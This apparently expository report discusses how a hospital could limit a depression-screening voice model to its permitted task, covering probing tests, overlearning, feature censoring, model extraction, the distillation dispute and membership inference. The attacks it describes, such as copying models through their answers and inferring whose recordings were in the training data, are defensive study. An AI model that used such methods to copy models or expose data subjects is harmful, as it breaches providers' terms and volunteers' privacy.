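The hospital could list the tasks that its model must not help with, or it could name the permitted task and rule out everything else. A list of forbidden tasks is easier to test, since each entry can have its own data and score, but it covers only the tasks the hospital thought of. Kintsugi would probably not have listed detecting faked voices, which its team discovered by accident.

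Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, found that a model trained to refuse forbidden requests can fail to refuse many that its training didn't list. They trained a language model to carry out six kinds of text task, such as summarising, and to refuse requests involving mathematics and programming. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model refused 95% of the forbidden requests but only 28% of requests that were on neither the permitted nor the forbidden list. When they swapped the lists, it refused 99% and 52% respectively. More varied examples of forbidden requests improved the results, so a long, mixed list is better than a short one.

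Yunis and colleagues came closer to an allowed list with a separate classifier that uses the model's activations to allow or block each request. In the same two set-ups, it blocked 91% and 93% of requests on neither list, but it also blocked 19% and 4% of the permitted ones. This could work on a server that the hospital controls, but anyone who has the weights can run the model without the classifier.

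Building an allowed list into the weights is harder, because the same features often serve several tasks. Suppose the voice model relies on how slowly and flatly a person speaks. Those features probably also carry information about age, and the hospital cannot remove them without making the depression score worse. A model may also regain a forbidden ability after it is removed. According to *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025), it may rebuild a dangerous skill, such as a particular chemical synthesis, by combining harmless knowledge that it kept.

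Deng and colleagues offer a narrow block and a broad one. The narrow block needs labelled examples and suppresses one task, such as guessing race from photographs of faces, but can leave other tasks on the same photographs working. The broad block needs no labels and suppresses every classification task on those photographs, which would suit a developer whose permitted task uses a different kind of picture. The hospital's permitted and restricted tasks both use voices, so a broad block would risk disrupting the depression score as well.

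Another broad approach works during the original training. *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (2026) describes models that fine-tune poorly across a set of standard language tasks unless the user has a secret mask, a record of which weights to train. This approach doesn't require anyone to predict which tasks to forbid, but whoever holds the mask can still adapt the model, so it restrains outsiders but not the hospital.

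The hospital can use both kinds of list in its promise. An allowed list is practical for the conditions on use, because the hospital only has to name the clinics and situations it accepts. For the weights, it needs a list of restricted tasks that it can measure, and a way for outsiders to add tasks.

### How much of the head start survives

A lock is a change to the model meant to stop it from being useful for restricted tasks. Testing a locked model as delivered is a poor way to measure how well the lock works, because even an unlocked model can fail a task it hasn't been trained on. Deng and colleagues' unprotected image model scored 9% on the new task before further training, no better than guessing among ten categories, and 85% afterward. The hospital therefore has to train the locked model on the restricted task, as a reuser would, before scoring it.

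It also needs something to compare the score with. An insurer with enough labelled calls can build a claims predictor without the hospital's help, and no lock can prevent that. The from-scratch baseline is what someone could achieve with the same data and no access to the model. The residual advantage is the share of the model's head start over this baseline that survives the lock:

residual advantage = (locked − scratch) / (unlocked − scratch)

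All three scores are measured after training on the restricted task with the same data and budget. Suppose the unlocked model reaches 80%, a model trained from scratch reaches 60%, and the locked model reaches 70%. The unlocked model's head start was 20 points and the locked model keeps 10 of them, so the residual advantage is 10/20, or 0.5. A value of 1 means the lock had no effect, and a value of 0 means the locked model is no more useful for the restricted task than a model trained from scratch.

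The value can fall below zero. If the locked model reached only 40%, the formula would give −1. In Deng and colleagues' main test, the locked model ended at 15%, which gives about −2.1. A negative value means no more protection than zero, because nobody has to use the locked model. As Deng and colleagues point out, the reuser can always train from scratch instead. An insurer that gets 40% from the hospital's model will discard it, train from scratch and get 60%. The hospital should count every negative value as zero, especially before averaging over several tasks, because a large negative value on one task could hide a failure on another.

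The insurer may have a better alternative than starting afresh. Suppose it can fine-tune an open speech model such as Whisper and reach 78%. It will then get 78% whether the hospital's locked model can reach 70% or only 40%. Without the lock it would have got 80%, so the lock lowers its result by two points. The residual advantage shows how much the hospital's model still contributes, but measuring how much the lock protects applicants requires comparing the insurer's best option with and without the lock.

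The ratio also becomes unreliable when the head start is small. If the unlocked model beats the baseline by two points and each score could be off by one, the ratio could take almost any value. The hospital should therefore publish the three scores along with the ratio. It should also test several amounts of data, because a head start usually matters most when examples are scarce. An insurer with very many labelled calls may gain little from the hospital's model.

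When the amount of training is fixed, a model that learns slowly can look like one that can't learn the task at all. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* therefore also compares how much training each model needs, and reports that the unlocked model could match the locked model's best result with 4.8 times less training text. If more computing would close the gap, the lock only raises the amount of computing needed, and the hospital should state that amount.

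### A specification for the voice model

The figures in the specification below are invented, and a real hospital would set its own after a pilot study. The hospital has no insurance claims to test with, so it uses hospital admission within a year as a stand-in. The residual advantage covers only the restricted tasks, so separate conditions govern who may use the depression score.

| Part of the promise | What the hospital commits to | What would prove it false |
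|---|---|---|
| Permitted task | The model scores depression from 30 seconds of an adult's speech, with sensitivity and specificity of at least 70%, both under and over the age of 60 | In either age group, a test on 300 new patients with depression and 300 without puts one of the figures below 65%, which allows five points for chance |
| Permitted use | Only clinics on a published list run the model, only on patients with an appointment, and the score goes only into the patient's medical record | A recording has no matching appointment, or a score turns up anywhere else |
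| Restricted tasks | The model gives little help with estimating age, alcohol dependence or admission to hospital within a year | The residual advantage on any of these tasks is above 0.2 |
| Assumed reuser | The limit of 0.2 holds against someone who has the complete file, knows about the lock, has 1,000 or 10,000 labelled recordings and €20,000 for computing, and uses any published training method | A tester within these limits gets a higher value, repeated over five training runs |
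| Duration | The conditions on use bind the hospital and any later owner for ten years. The hospital repeats the tests every year with new methods and with tasks that outsiders propose | The hospital or a later owner drops the conditions early, skips a test or withholds a result |

The insurer breaches these terms whether or not its support programme counts as medical care, because it is not on the list of clinics, its callers have no appointments, and it keeps the scores in its own files. A listed clinic that secretly reads its patients' scores to an insurer over the telephone would also be in breach, but the hospital's records would not show it.

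## Testing a narrow model for other abilities

According to the hospital's specification, its voice model gives little help with estimating age, alcohol dependence or admission to hospital. A tester can check this by training a probe on the model's activations or fine-tuning the model on a little data for the restricted task. Both tests involve training on labelled examples, so a good score may reflect what was learned from those examples. The tester can only tell how much the hospital's model contributed by comparing it with other models.

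### Training a probe

Suppose the tester has recordings from a few thousand people of known age. A probing test for age then takes four steps:

1. The tester divides the speakers into three groups, so that no voice appears in more than one.
2. The tester runs all the recordings through the unchanged model and saves every layer's activations.
3. For each layer, the tester trains classifiers on the first group's activations to predict age. A linear classifier, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, is the usual start. A small neural network can pick up more complicated patterns.
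4. The tester picks the layer and classifier that do best on the second group and reports their score on the third.

The simplest control is chance, the score from always giving the most common answer. If 60% of the speakers are under 50, a probe that always answers "under 50" is right 60% of the time, so a score of 62% is hardly evidence that the model encodes age.

A better control is a network of the same design as the depression screener, with its weights left at their random starting values. The tester repeats the four steps on this network. It has learned nothing, but it still turns different recordings into different numbers, and a probe with enough labelled examples can often find a pattern in them. The probe's score on the random network therefore comes from the recordings and the tester's labels. Probing a public model such as Whisper is also useful, because an insurer could use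 that instead of the screener.

### Fine-tuning on a little data

The fine-tuning test copies what a reuser would actually do:

1. The tester cuts off the model's last layers and attaches new ones for the restricted task.
2. The tester trains the result on a small labelled set, usually letting the old weights change as well.
3. The tester trains a second network of the same design on the same examples, starting from random weights. This gives the from-scratch baseline.
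4. The tester tries several training settings and cutting points, and compares the best results on new speakers.

Both tests use a network with random weights. The control for a probe keeps those weights fixed and trains only the probe, while the from-scratch baseline trains all the weights. The fine-tuned model's head start is its lead over that baseline.

The two tests can give different results. A probe may easily read age from the activations even when the model gives an insurer no head start, because the insurer could do just as well with the same recordings alone. A probe can also miss information that fine-tuning would bring out, because the probe uses the activations as they are.

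### Overlearning

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, ran both tests on models trained on seven datasets of faces, photographs, text and health records. They found that a model trained for a simple task also learns to recognise things the task does not involve, and they introduced the term "overlearning" for this.

Their most striking example is a small network that tells men from women. They trained it on 74,000 photographs of 500 people, and it was right 98.77% of the time. They then trained a probe on its last layer of activations to identify which of the 500 people was in the picture. The probe was right 33.65% of the time, compared with 1.42% for always naming the most photographed person. Knowing the person's gender could at most double that baseline, to 2.84%, so the activations contained far more information about each face than the gender task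 required.

Other models gave similar results. Using a network that estimated the age of a tweet's author, a probe identified the author from 151 people 38% of the time, compared with 7% by chance. Using one that separated indoor from outdoor scenes, a probe identified the scene type from 365 options 31% of the time, compared with 1.4% by chance.

Song and Shmatikov also trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, then probed them with faces of four races. The probes' accuracy at identifying race was 61.95% for the classifier trained only on White faces, 61.99% for Black, 60.85% for Asian and 60.81% for Indian. Chance was 42.52%, and accuracy for a classifier trained on all races was 62.18%. Leaving the other races out of the training data therefore barely reduced the probes' accuracy.

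This result does not show that the gender classifiers had learned about race. The probe was trained on examples labeled by race, so it may have learned to predict race from general features such as edges, shading and shapes. Song and Shmatikov compared these probes with chance, which cannot separate the two explanations. Comparing them with probes trained on a random network's features might have done so.

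Their fine-tuning test is more informative because it includes a comparison with models trained from scratch. They kept the trained early layers of each image model, replaced the rest, and fine-tuned the result on a dataset 2% to 10% the size of the original training data. The smallest dataset had two or three pictures of each of the 500 people. The repurposed gender classifier was 7 to 15 percentage points more accurate at identifying people than a model trained from scratch, depending on the amount of data. For the tweets, the advantage was 13 points with the least data and 7 with the most.

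Song and Shmatikov's own figures contradict their claim that repurposed models "always outperform those trained from scratch". On the health records, where the original model predicted a measure of mortality risk and the new task was to estimate age, the differences between repurposed models and those trained from scratch were −0.57, +0.22, −1.21, −0.99 and +0.35 points, so repurposing gave no overall advantage. Yet a probe on the same original model had put patients in the right age band 33% of the time, against 16% by chance. A tester who relied on the probe would have concluded that the model was useful for estimating age, even though someone reusing it with a few thousand records would have gained nothing from it.

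The health model was a two-layer network with 112 yes-or-no entries per patient, so it may have had little to learn that would be useful for other tasks. Sound is more like photographs, because a network has to learn how to describe a voice before it can score one. Someone reusing the network wants that ability to describe voices.

Song and Shmatikov offer a similar explanation. They compared the layers of models trained on the original tasks with those of models trained directly on the sensitive ones, and found that the early layers became very similar soon after training began. They also suspect that more varied data lead to more general features. Given the same number of pictures, a gender classifier trained on 500 people moved further from its random starting point than one trained on 50. If they are right, a hospital that recruits more varied volunteers, as it should for accuracy, will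 also make its model easier to repurpose.

They conclude from this that regulators should concentrate on how people apply models, because nobody can list everything a model has learned and so nobody can ask volunteers to consent to it. They are right that such a list is impossible. Testing is still useful, though, because the head start on any particular task can be measured, and on the health records it was zero.

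### Race in medical images

Radiologists generally assume that they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The networks' AUC, a ranking score on which guessing gives 0.5 and perfection gives 1, was 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

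Gichoya and colleagues looked for an ordinary explanation of how their models identified a patient's race from medical images. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and a patient's diagnoses with at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and build together reached about 0.65. The signal was not confined to one part of the image, since a ninth of the image was usually enough. They never identified the features responsible.

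Gichoya and colleagues trained these networks directly to predict race, so the scores show that the images contain information about a patient's race. The result is often quoted as if it showed that diagnostic models learn this information too, but testing that requires probing a diagnostic model.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) ran this test with proper controls in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. They trained a network to detect 14 conditions on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays from Stanford. They then froze the network, replaced its last layer and trained the new layer to recognise race. It scored between 0.78 and 0.80, depending on the racial group. Without further comparisons, these scores are not clear evidence that a disease detector learns race.

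A network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, scored between 0.77 and 0.79 on the same test, although it had never processed a medical image before. A network with random weights scored between 0.67 and 0.75. Most of the apparent ability to identify race therefore came from the X-rays and the labels used in the test, and training on disease added almost nothing beyond what a free model trained on photographs provides.

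Glocker and colleagues wanted to know whether the disease detector used race in its diagnoses, and they explain why a probe cannot settle that. For example, a classifier might sort crosses and circles by colour, blue or orange, and need both of the two numbers that describe each one. The same two numbers, weighted differently, might also separate the crosses from the circles. A probe for shape would then work perfectly, even though the classifier's decisions have nothing to do with shape. Glocker and colleagues conclude that a positive probe is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses some information.

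An insurer can attach its own output layer whether or not the model uses the information, so that question doesn't affect a single-purpose commitment, though it matters to a patient who might get a biased diagnosis. The most useful figure in the study for the commitment is the gap of about 0.01 between the disease detector and the ImageNet network. With a gap that small, an insurer that wanted a frozen network to build on could have downloaded the free ImageNet network and done almost as well.

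Later tests found weak to strong signals of race. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) trained a disease detector on X-rays from a Boston hospital and took several precautions known to reduce bias, such as using only frontal views. A probe for race scored 0.64 on new patients from that hospital and 0.62 on patients from Stanford. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) probed six general-purpose image models, four of them trained only on everyday images. Scores for telling Black from White patients ranged from 0.71 to 0.90.

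| What the tester trained | AUC for race from chest X-rays | Study |
|---|---|---|
| A whole network, directly on race | 0.91–0.99 | Gichoya and colleagues |
| A linear probe on six general image models | 0.71–0.90 | Kim and colleagues |
| A new last layer on a disease detector | 0.78–0.80 | Glocker and colleagues |
| A new last layer on an ImageNet network | 0.77–0.79 | Glocker and colleagues |
| A new last layer on a random network | 0.67–0.75 | Glocker and colleagues |
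| A new last layer on a disease detector | 0.62–0.64 | Sutariya and Petersen |

The studies chose their patients differently and compared different racial groups, so small differences between the rows mean little. The large difference is between the first row and the rest. Anyone with tens of thousands of labelled X-rays can train a network directly and get much better results than by probing a disease detector. A reuser with only a few hundred examples is a harder case for a hospital, and these studies provide little evidence about it. Gichoya and colleagues mention a study that comes closer, in which Jabbour and colleagues trained on large public collections, fine-tuned the last layers on X-rays from only 1,296 patients, and got an AUC of 0.66 for race.

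Frozen models for other medical images also carry demographic information, as X-ray models do. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) probed models for skin and eye images and found substantial information about patients' age and sex. They also found that X-ray models whose activations revealed more about patients tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups, which they take as a sign that the models use that information as a shortcut. Kim and colleagues are more sceptical, because removing the part of the activations from which a linear probe could predict race lowered the AUC for detecting disease by only 0.0015 on average.

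Having experts look at the images can't replace any of these tests. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compares a linear probe with three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience, on 480 chest X-rays. The probe was better than the radiologists at telling patients' sex, age and race.

An insurer may be more interested in a patient's finances. In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict a patient's type of health insurance, a strong indicator of income in the United States, using only X-rays that showed no disease. The study's 2025 preprint reports AUCs of about 0.70 and 0.68 on two collections, which age, race and sex were unlikely to explain. Like the study by Gichoya and colleagues, this one shows what the images contain.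 It also suggests a task to restrict that few hospitals would think to list.

### Mistakes in the tester's own data

A tester can also create an ability by choosing the wrong examples. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, trained networks on heart ultrasound videos from two Californian hospital systems. The networks could predict a patient's sex and estimate age to within about nine years, but they could not reliably predict race. At one of the hospital systems, the AUC for predicting race from the standard view was between 0.54 and 0.60.

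Duffy and colleagues then changed the mix of patients in the training data. In one version, 80% of the White patients were men and 80% of the others were women. They could move the score for race anywhere from 0.53 to 0.85 by varying such imbalances in sex or age. The network was recognising sex or age, which the choice of patients had tied to race, rather than getting better at recognising race itself.

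The same thing could happen with voices. If most of the tester's older speakers used landlines and most of the younger ones used smartphones, a probe for age could score well by detecting the type of phone. The hospital might then abandon a harmless model. To avoid this, the tester should balance the groups for sex, recording equipment and illness, and repeat the test on recordings from somewhere else.

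Recordings bring a further problem, because one person usually supplies several. Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, trained three depression detectors of varying complexity on a standard set of interviews. They kept the amount of training data constant and varied only whether the same speakers appeared in training and testing. The detectors were far less accurate when the test speakers were new. A detector trained on a person's voice can apparently recognise that person in testing and repeat the diagnosis from the training data.

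A test with shared speakers would exaggerate how well the hospital's model detects depression. Also, if the features that indicate depression are closely mixed with those that identify a speaker, as Yeh and colleagues conclude, a depression screener may well be usable for recognizing voices, so the hospital should add identifying speakers to its list of restricted tasks.

A probe can go wrong in the same way. *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) uses 100 two-second clips of five speakers to audit four models built to recognise everyday sounds. It trains a linear probe to predict the speaker's gender and splits the data by clip, so all five voices can appear in both the training and test sets. The probe could succeed by memorising which two of the five voices are female. The paper acknowledges that its gender results apply only to these speakers. Even if the data were split by speaker,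 five speakers would be too few to support a claim about people in general.

### Evo 2, a model with a deliberate gap

Testers usually don't know in advance what a model should be unable to do, but they do for Evo 2, an open-weight model of genetic sequences. Its developers left a broad class of viruses out of its training data to reduce the risk of misuse, and the finished model did poorly on tasks involving those viruses.

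Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, ran both tests on Evo 2. One evaluation measures how closely the ranking of the model's predictions matches the ranking of laboratory results, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Evo 2 scored 0.034 as released. After fine-tuning on the kind of data its developers had filtered out, it scored 0.164, close to a comparable model trained on unfiltered data. A linear probe on the unmodified Evo 2 scored 0.159 on a slightly smaller test set. Despite its low score, the released model's activations already supported predictions about as good as those it gave after fine-tuning.

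Wei and colleagues ran a control that many probing studies lack. They trained the same probe on Llama 3.1, a Meta language model that has as many layers as Evo 2 and equally wide activations but had not been trained on genetic sequences. Evo 2 scored 52.8% higher, which puts Llama's score at about 0.10. On a second evaluation, Evo 2 scored 0.46, 77% higher than Llama, so Llama must have scored about 0.26.

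A model with no training in genetics reached more than half of Evo 2's score on both evaluations. The probe's training examples explain that part of Evo 2's score better than anything the filter failed to keep out does. The remainder is evidence for Wei and colleagues' conclusion that Evo 2 picked up relevant knowledge despite the filtering, but the effect is smaller than the jump from 0.034 to 0.159 suggests.

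The filter remained partly effective after fine-tuning. Evo 2 quickly improved on groups closely related to the new training examples, including groups that Wei and colleagues had kept out of fine-tuning. On more distant groups, the improvement was weak in one case and absent in the other. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *ViroBench* that the performance of 66 models of genetic sequences, including the Evo family, dropped sharply on unfamiliar groups. Wei and colleagues stress that even the improved scores are modest and do not show that Evo 2 is a real-world threat.

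### Censoring the features

If a test finds an unwanted ability, the hospital can try to retrain the model without it. Song and Shmatikov tested two ways of censoring a model's features, which means training the model so that its activations hide a chosen attribute.

The more common method is adversarial training, which involves three networks. An encoder *E* turns a picture *x* into activations *z*. A classifier *C* uses *z* to predict the permitted label *y*, such as gender, and a discriminator *D* uses *z* to predict the forbidden attribute *s*, such as the person's identity. Training looks for

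min over *E*, *C* of max over *D* of the average of [γ log *D*(*s* | *z*) − log *C*(*y* | *z*)]

The discriminator is trained to make the first term large by identifying people correctly. The encoder is trained to make it small by hiding their identities and, together with the classifier, to keep the gender prediction accurate. The number γ sets the weight given to hiding identities. The other method limits how much the activations reveal about both the forbidden attribute and the input as a whole.

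Adversarial training hardly helped on the last layer of the face model, where a new probe still identified people 30% of the time, down from 34%. The other method reduced this to 11% and lowered gender accuracy by about one point. It worked best on the indoor and outdoor scenes, where recognition of the scene type fell from 31% to 2.3%, close to chance, while accuracy on the permitted task fell by 1.6 points. On the tweets, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 18 points on the permitted task, estimating age, but by only 4 points on identifying the author.

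A better attack overcame some of this protection. Song and Shmatikov trained their own model to identify people, then trained a small network to translate the censored activations into ones resembling their model's. After adversarial censoring, this raised identification to about 40%. The network's only input was the censored activations, so they must still have contained the information. The original probe had reached only 34% on the uncensored model, so that figure was probably too low as well.

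Someone reusing a model can also build on any of its layers, so hiding identity in the last layer doesn't stop them from using the others. Song and Shmatikov therefore used adversarial training to censor the face model's five layers one at a time, and tried to repurpose each resulting model from every layer. The table treats a negative head start as no head start.

| Censored layer | Gender accuracy lost at γ = 0.5 | Largest head start left | Gender accuracy lost at γ = 1 | Largest head start left |
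|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nearest the picture) | 1.7 points | 0.5 points | 45.3 points | none |
| 2 | 2.9 points | 1.0 points | 20.3 points | none |
| 3 | 0.6 points | 1.5 points | 45.2 points | none |
| 4 | 0.2 points | 6.7 points | 0.5 points | 5.8 points |
| 5 (nearest the output) | none | 7.4 points | 0.9 points | 5.6 points |

Censoring the late layers lowered accuracy only slightly but left a large head start on other abilities. Censoring the early layers removed most or all of that head start, but at full strength it lowered the gender classifier's accuracy by 45 points to 53.5%, which is no better than guessing.

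Song and Shmatikov conclude that censoring cannot prevent overlearning "except at the cost of destroying the model's accuracy", but their figures for moderate censoring are less bleak. With γ at 0.5, censoring the third layer lowered accuracy by 0.6 points and left a head start of at most 1.5 points. A hospital might accept that. But these figures come from one small network and one set of faces, and they depend heavily on the choice of γ. They also don't report testing models censored in the early layers against their translation attack, which had already undone much of the censoring elsewhere.

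More recent work on medical images gives similar reasons for caution. Kim and colleagues removed everything that a linear classifier could use to predict sex or race from their models' activations, but a small neural network could still predict sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91. A linear probe would have missed this remaining information. The tester should therefore use a probe at least as powerful as the discriminator used in training, and preferably several of different designs.

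Yang and colleagues had more success with adversarial training, which narrowed the gaps in error rates between groups of patients with little loss of diagnostic performance, at least on data from the same source as the training data. But they were aiming for fairer diagnosis, which is easier to achieve than hiding race from someone who can retrain the model.

Sutariya and Petersen instead changed the images, cropping each X-ray to a box around the lungs before training. On patients from the other hospital, the probe's score for race fell from 0.62 to 0.59, while the score for disease stayed almost the same. On new patients from the original hospital, cropping made no difference to the race score. Blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them lowered the race score at the other hospital further, to 0.57, but also lowered the disease score there from 0.74 to 0.70. The test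 images were prepared in the same way as the training images, but an insurer with the model file could give it whole X-rays.

Censoring also requires labelled examples of whatever the hospital wants to hide. The hospital probably knows its volunteers' ages, so it could train a discriminator on those. To hide alcohol dependence, it would need to ask them about their drinking, which means collecting more sensitive data. Labels don't help if all the volunteers have the same value of an attribute, because the discriminator has no differences to learn from. Yet the model can still reveal that attribute. For example, a probe can distinguish four races from the activations of a gender classifier trained only on White faces.

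## What can be taken from a model through its answers

Suppose the hospital keeps its depression screener on its own server. Clinics send in recordings and receive scores, and no outsider has the model file. The insurer can no longer fine-tune the weights or attach a probe to the activations. But if it can send recordings, perhaps through a clinic it owns, it can collect thousands of scores. It could use those scores to train a copy of the model or to work out whose recordings were in the training data. It might even get the model to do another task by sending specially built recordings.

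### Copying a model

In model extraction, someone collects a model's answers and trains another model to reproduce them. The insurer would run its callers' recordings through the hospital's server, save the scores, and train its own network to predict them. It would not need to know which callers are depressed, because the scores would serve as training labels in place of diagnoses. Kintsugi needed questionnaires from more than 23,000 people to train its screener. The insurer would only have to pay for the queries to get its labels, though they would include the hospital model's mistakes.

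An outsider can copy some simple models exactly. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed this for logistic regression, which outputs a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + β)))

Here x is a list of d input numbers, w is a list of d weights, and β is one more constant. Rearranging the formula gives log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β. Each answer therefore supplies one linear equation, and d + 1 equations are normally enough to find all d + 1 unknowns. Tramèr and colleagues tested this method, and a separate one for decision trees, on models they had set up on Amazon's and BigML's commercial services. Copying each model took between 650 and 4,013 queries and at most 35 minutes, and every copy agreed with its original on all the inputs they tested.

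Large networks are much harder to copy exactly. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered only the last layer of two OpenAI language models, ada and babbage, for under $20. This layer turns one or two thousand hidden numbers into a score for each of tens of thousands of possible next words or word pieces. The lists of scores can vary in only as many independent ways as there are hidden numbers, so an outsider who collects enough lists can work out how wide the layer is and, with more algebra, its weights up to a linear transformation. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder. Carlini and colleagues say that known methods for recovering whole networks do not scale to language models, partly because these models are so much larger and take in text, which an attacker cannot adjust by tiny amounts.

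The insurer only needs a model about as good as the hospital's at picking out depressed callers, though, not the hospital's weights. Once it has such a copy, it can run and fine-tune it offline, outside the original's access controls and usage limits (*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, 2026). Because the copy has different weights, it lacks any lock that the hospital built into its own.

The screener's latent abilities probably don't carry over either. A network trained to predict depression scores learns that task, and most of its other abilities will come from whatever model the insurer started with. So extraction is mainly a way to reuse the screener's existing function.

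### The dispute over distillation

Training a model on the answers of a stronger one is called distillation, and AI companies routinely do it with their own models to make cheaper versions. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to train competing models. This restriction limits the purposes the answers may be used for, and in 2026 it became the subject of a dispute between the American and Chinese governments.

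In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

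In September, a joint advisory by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) extended the accusation to Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI and described distillation as the core of the six companies' development strategy. Some of its details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025, months before either of those American models.

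China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and said American companies had distilled Chinese models too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Chen and Li, writing in the state-run Global Times, complained that the advisory offered no evidence.

A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), shows that distilling American models has become ordinary industrial practice in China. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples, and used these to further train an Alibaba model. It is less clear how much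 distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason the gap with American models has narrowed, while two people familiar with the developers' work called it one factor among several.

Whoever is right about that, the episode shows how hard it is to enforce a limit on what people do with answers. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, and its terms prohibited this use. Yet the 16 million exchanges were spread over 24,000 accounts, an average of fewer than 700 each, which would be unremarkable for a business customer. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by patterns such as many accounts sending very similar prompts aimed at the same skill.

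Anthropic also warns that distilled copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It reports no test of this, but the claim is plausible because a developer who wants a model's skills has little reason to collect its refusals.

Reuters describes distillation as a way to preserve selected skills in a smaller system. It does not reproduce everything a leading language model can do, which gives OpenAI some protection. The hospital's screener has only one skill that matters, so this limit does not protect the hospital.

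### Making copying harder

The hospital could return less detail. Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries to copy some models when a service gave only the predicted category and no probability, but their copies still agreed with the originals on over 99% of inputs. If the hospital did this, doctors would see only whether a patient was flagged and could no longer tell a borderline case from a severe one.

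Limiting the number of queries would probably cost less. A clinic sees a predictable number of patients, and the hospital has already promised that every recording will match an appointment, so an insurer submitting 50,000 recorded calls would have to invent 50,000 appointments. The limits may become less effective over time, since *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that attacks need fewer and fewer queries, and that an attacker may finish copying a model before the provider reacts.

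The American agencies also advise companies to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation. I would not recommend this to a hospital. If it wrongly suspected a clinic, patients would get wrong scores and their doctors wouldn't know.

### Who was in the training data

The hospital told its volunteers that it would use their recordings to study mental illness. An insurer could use membership inference to check which of its customers' voices the hospital trained the model on, and so identify psychiatric patients among them. A volunteer's recording would then serve a purpose that the hospital ruled out, even though nobody gave the model a new function or passed on the recording. Restricting the model's tasks cannot prevent this, because the insurer needs only the model's ordinary depression scores. A model that leaks in this way may also count as personal data.

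The attack works because models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on than about new ones. In a strong version, the likelihood-ratio attack, the attacker trains hundreds of imitation models on similar data, half of them with the recording in question and half without it. The attacker then checks which group the real model's score fits better:

Λ = p(score | recording was in the training data) / p(score | recording was not)

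A large Λ suggests that the hospital trained on the recording. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) introduced the general approach and tested it on models built with Google's and Amazon's cloud services.

How well such an attack works depends heavily on how the developer trained the model. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) tested the likelihood-ratio attack on image classifiers. On one standard set of small photographs, the attack identified 10.3% of the training pictures while wrongly flagging one in every 1,000 pictures that were not used in training. Common measures against overfitting, which is when a model fits its training examples much better than new ones, lowered the share identified to 2.7% and raised the classifier's accuracy on new pictures from 93.6% to 94.1%.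 When the researchers also started from a model already trained on other pictures, the share identified fell to 0.5% and accuracy rose to 97.0%. A hospital that fine-tunes Whisper carefully may get some of the same benefit.

Jebreel and colleagues also argue that positive results are less reliable than earlier studies suggested. Suppose one in 100 candidates was in the training data, and the attacker must choose the cut-off using only imitation models. With the measures against overfitting in place, about 67% of the pictures the attack named really were training pictures, and this figure varied widely from model to model. They point out that this gives people some plausible deniability, which would help a volunteer in court. But an insurer doesn't need proof, and a rise from 1% to 67% in the chance that a customer was a psychiatric patient is more than enough reason to raise a premium. The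 volunteers' better protection is that, with such a strict cut-off, the attack finds well under 1% of the training examples.

The hospital's model is more exposed than a large language model in one respect, because a hospital with a few thousand recordings will normally train on them many times. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 language models to test the same attack. When a model went once through an amount of text matched to its size, as developers typically train large models, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7. Repetition made the attack stronger. For one small model, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when they trained it twice on half the text instead of once on all of it.

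An insurer is also unlikely to have the exact recording that a volunteer gave the hospital, but a different recording of the same person might be enough. Yeh and colleagues found that depression detectors perform much better on speakers they were trained on, which suggests that a model can respond differently to a voice from its training data even when the words are new.

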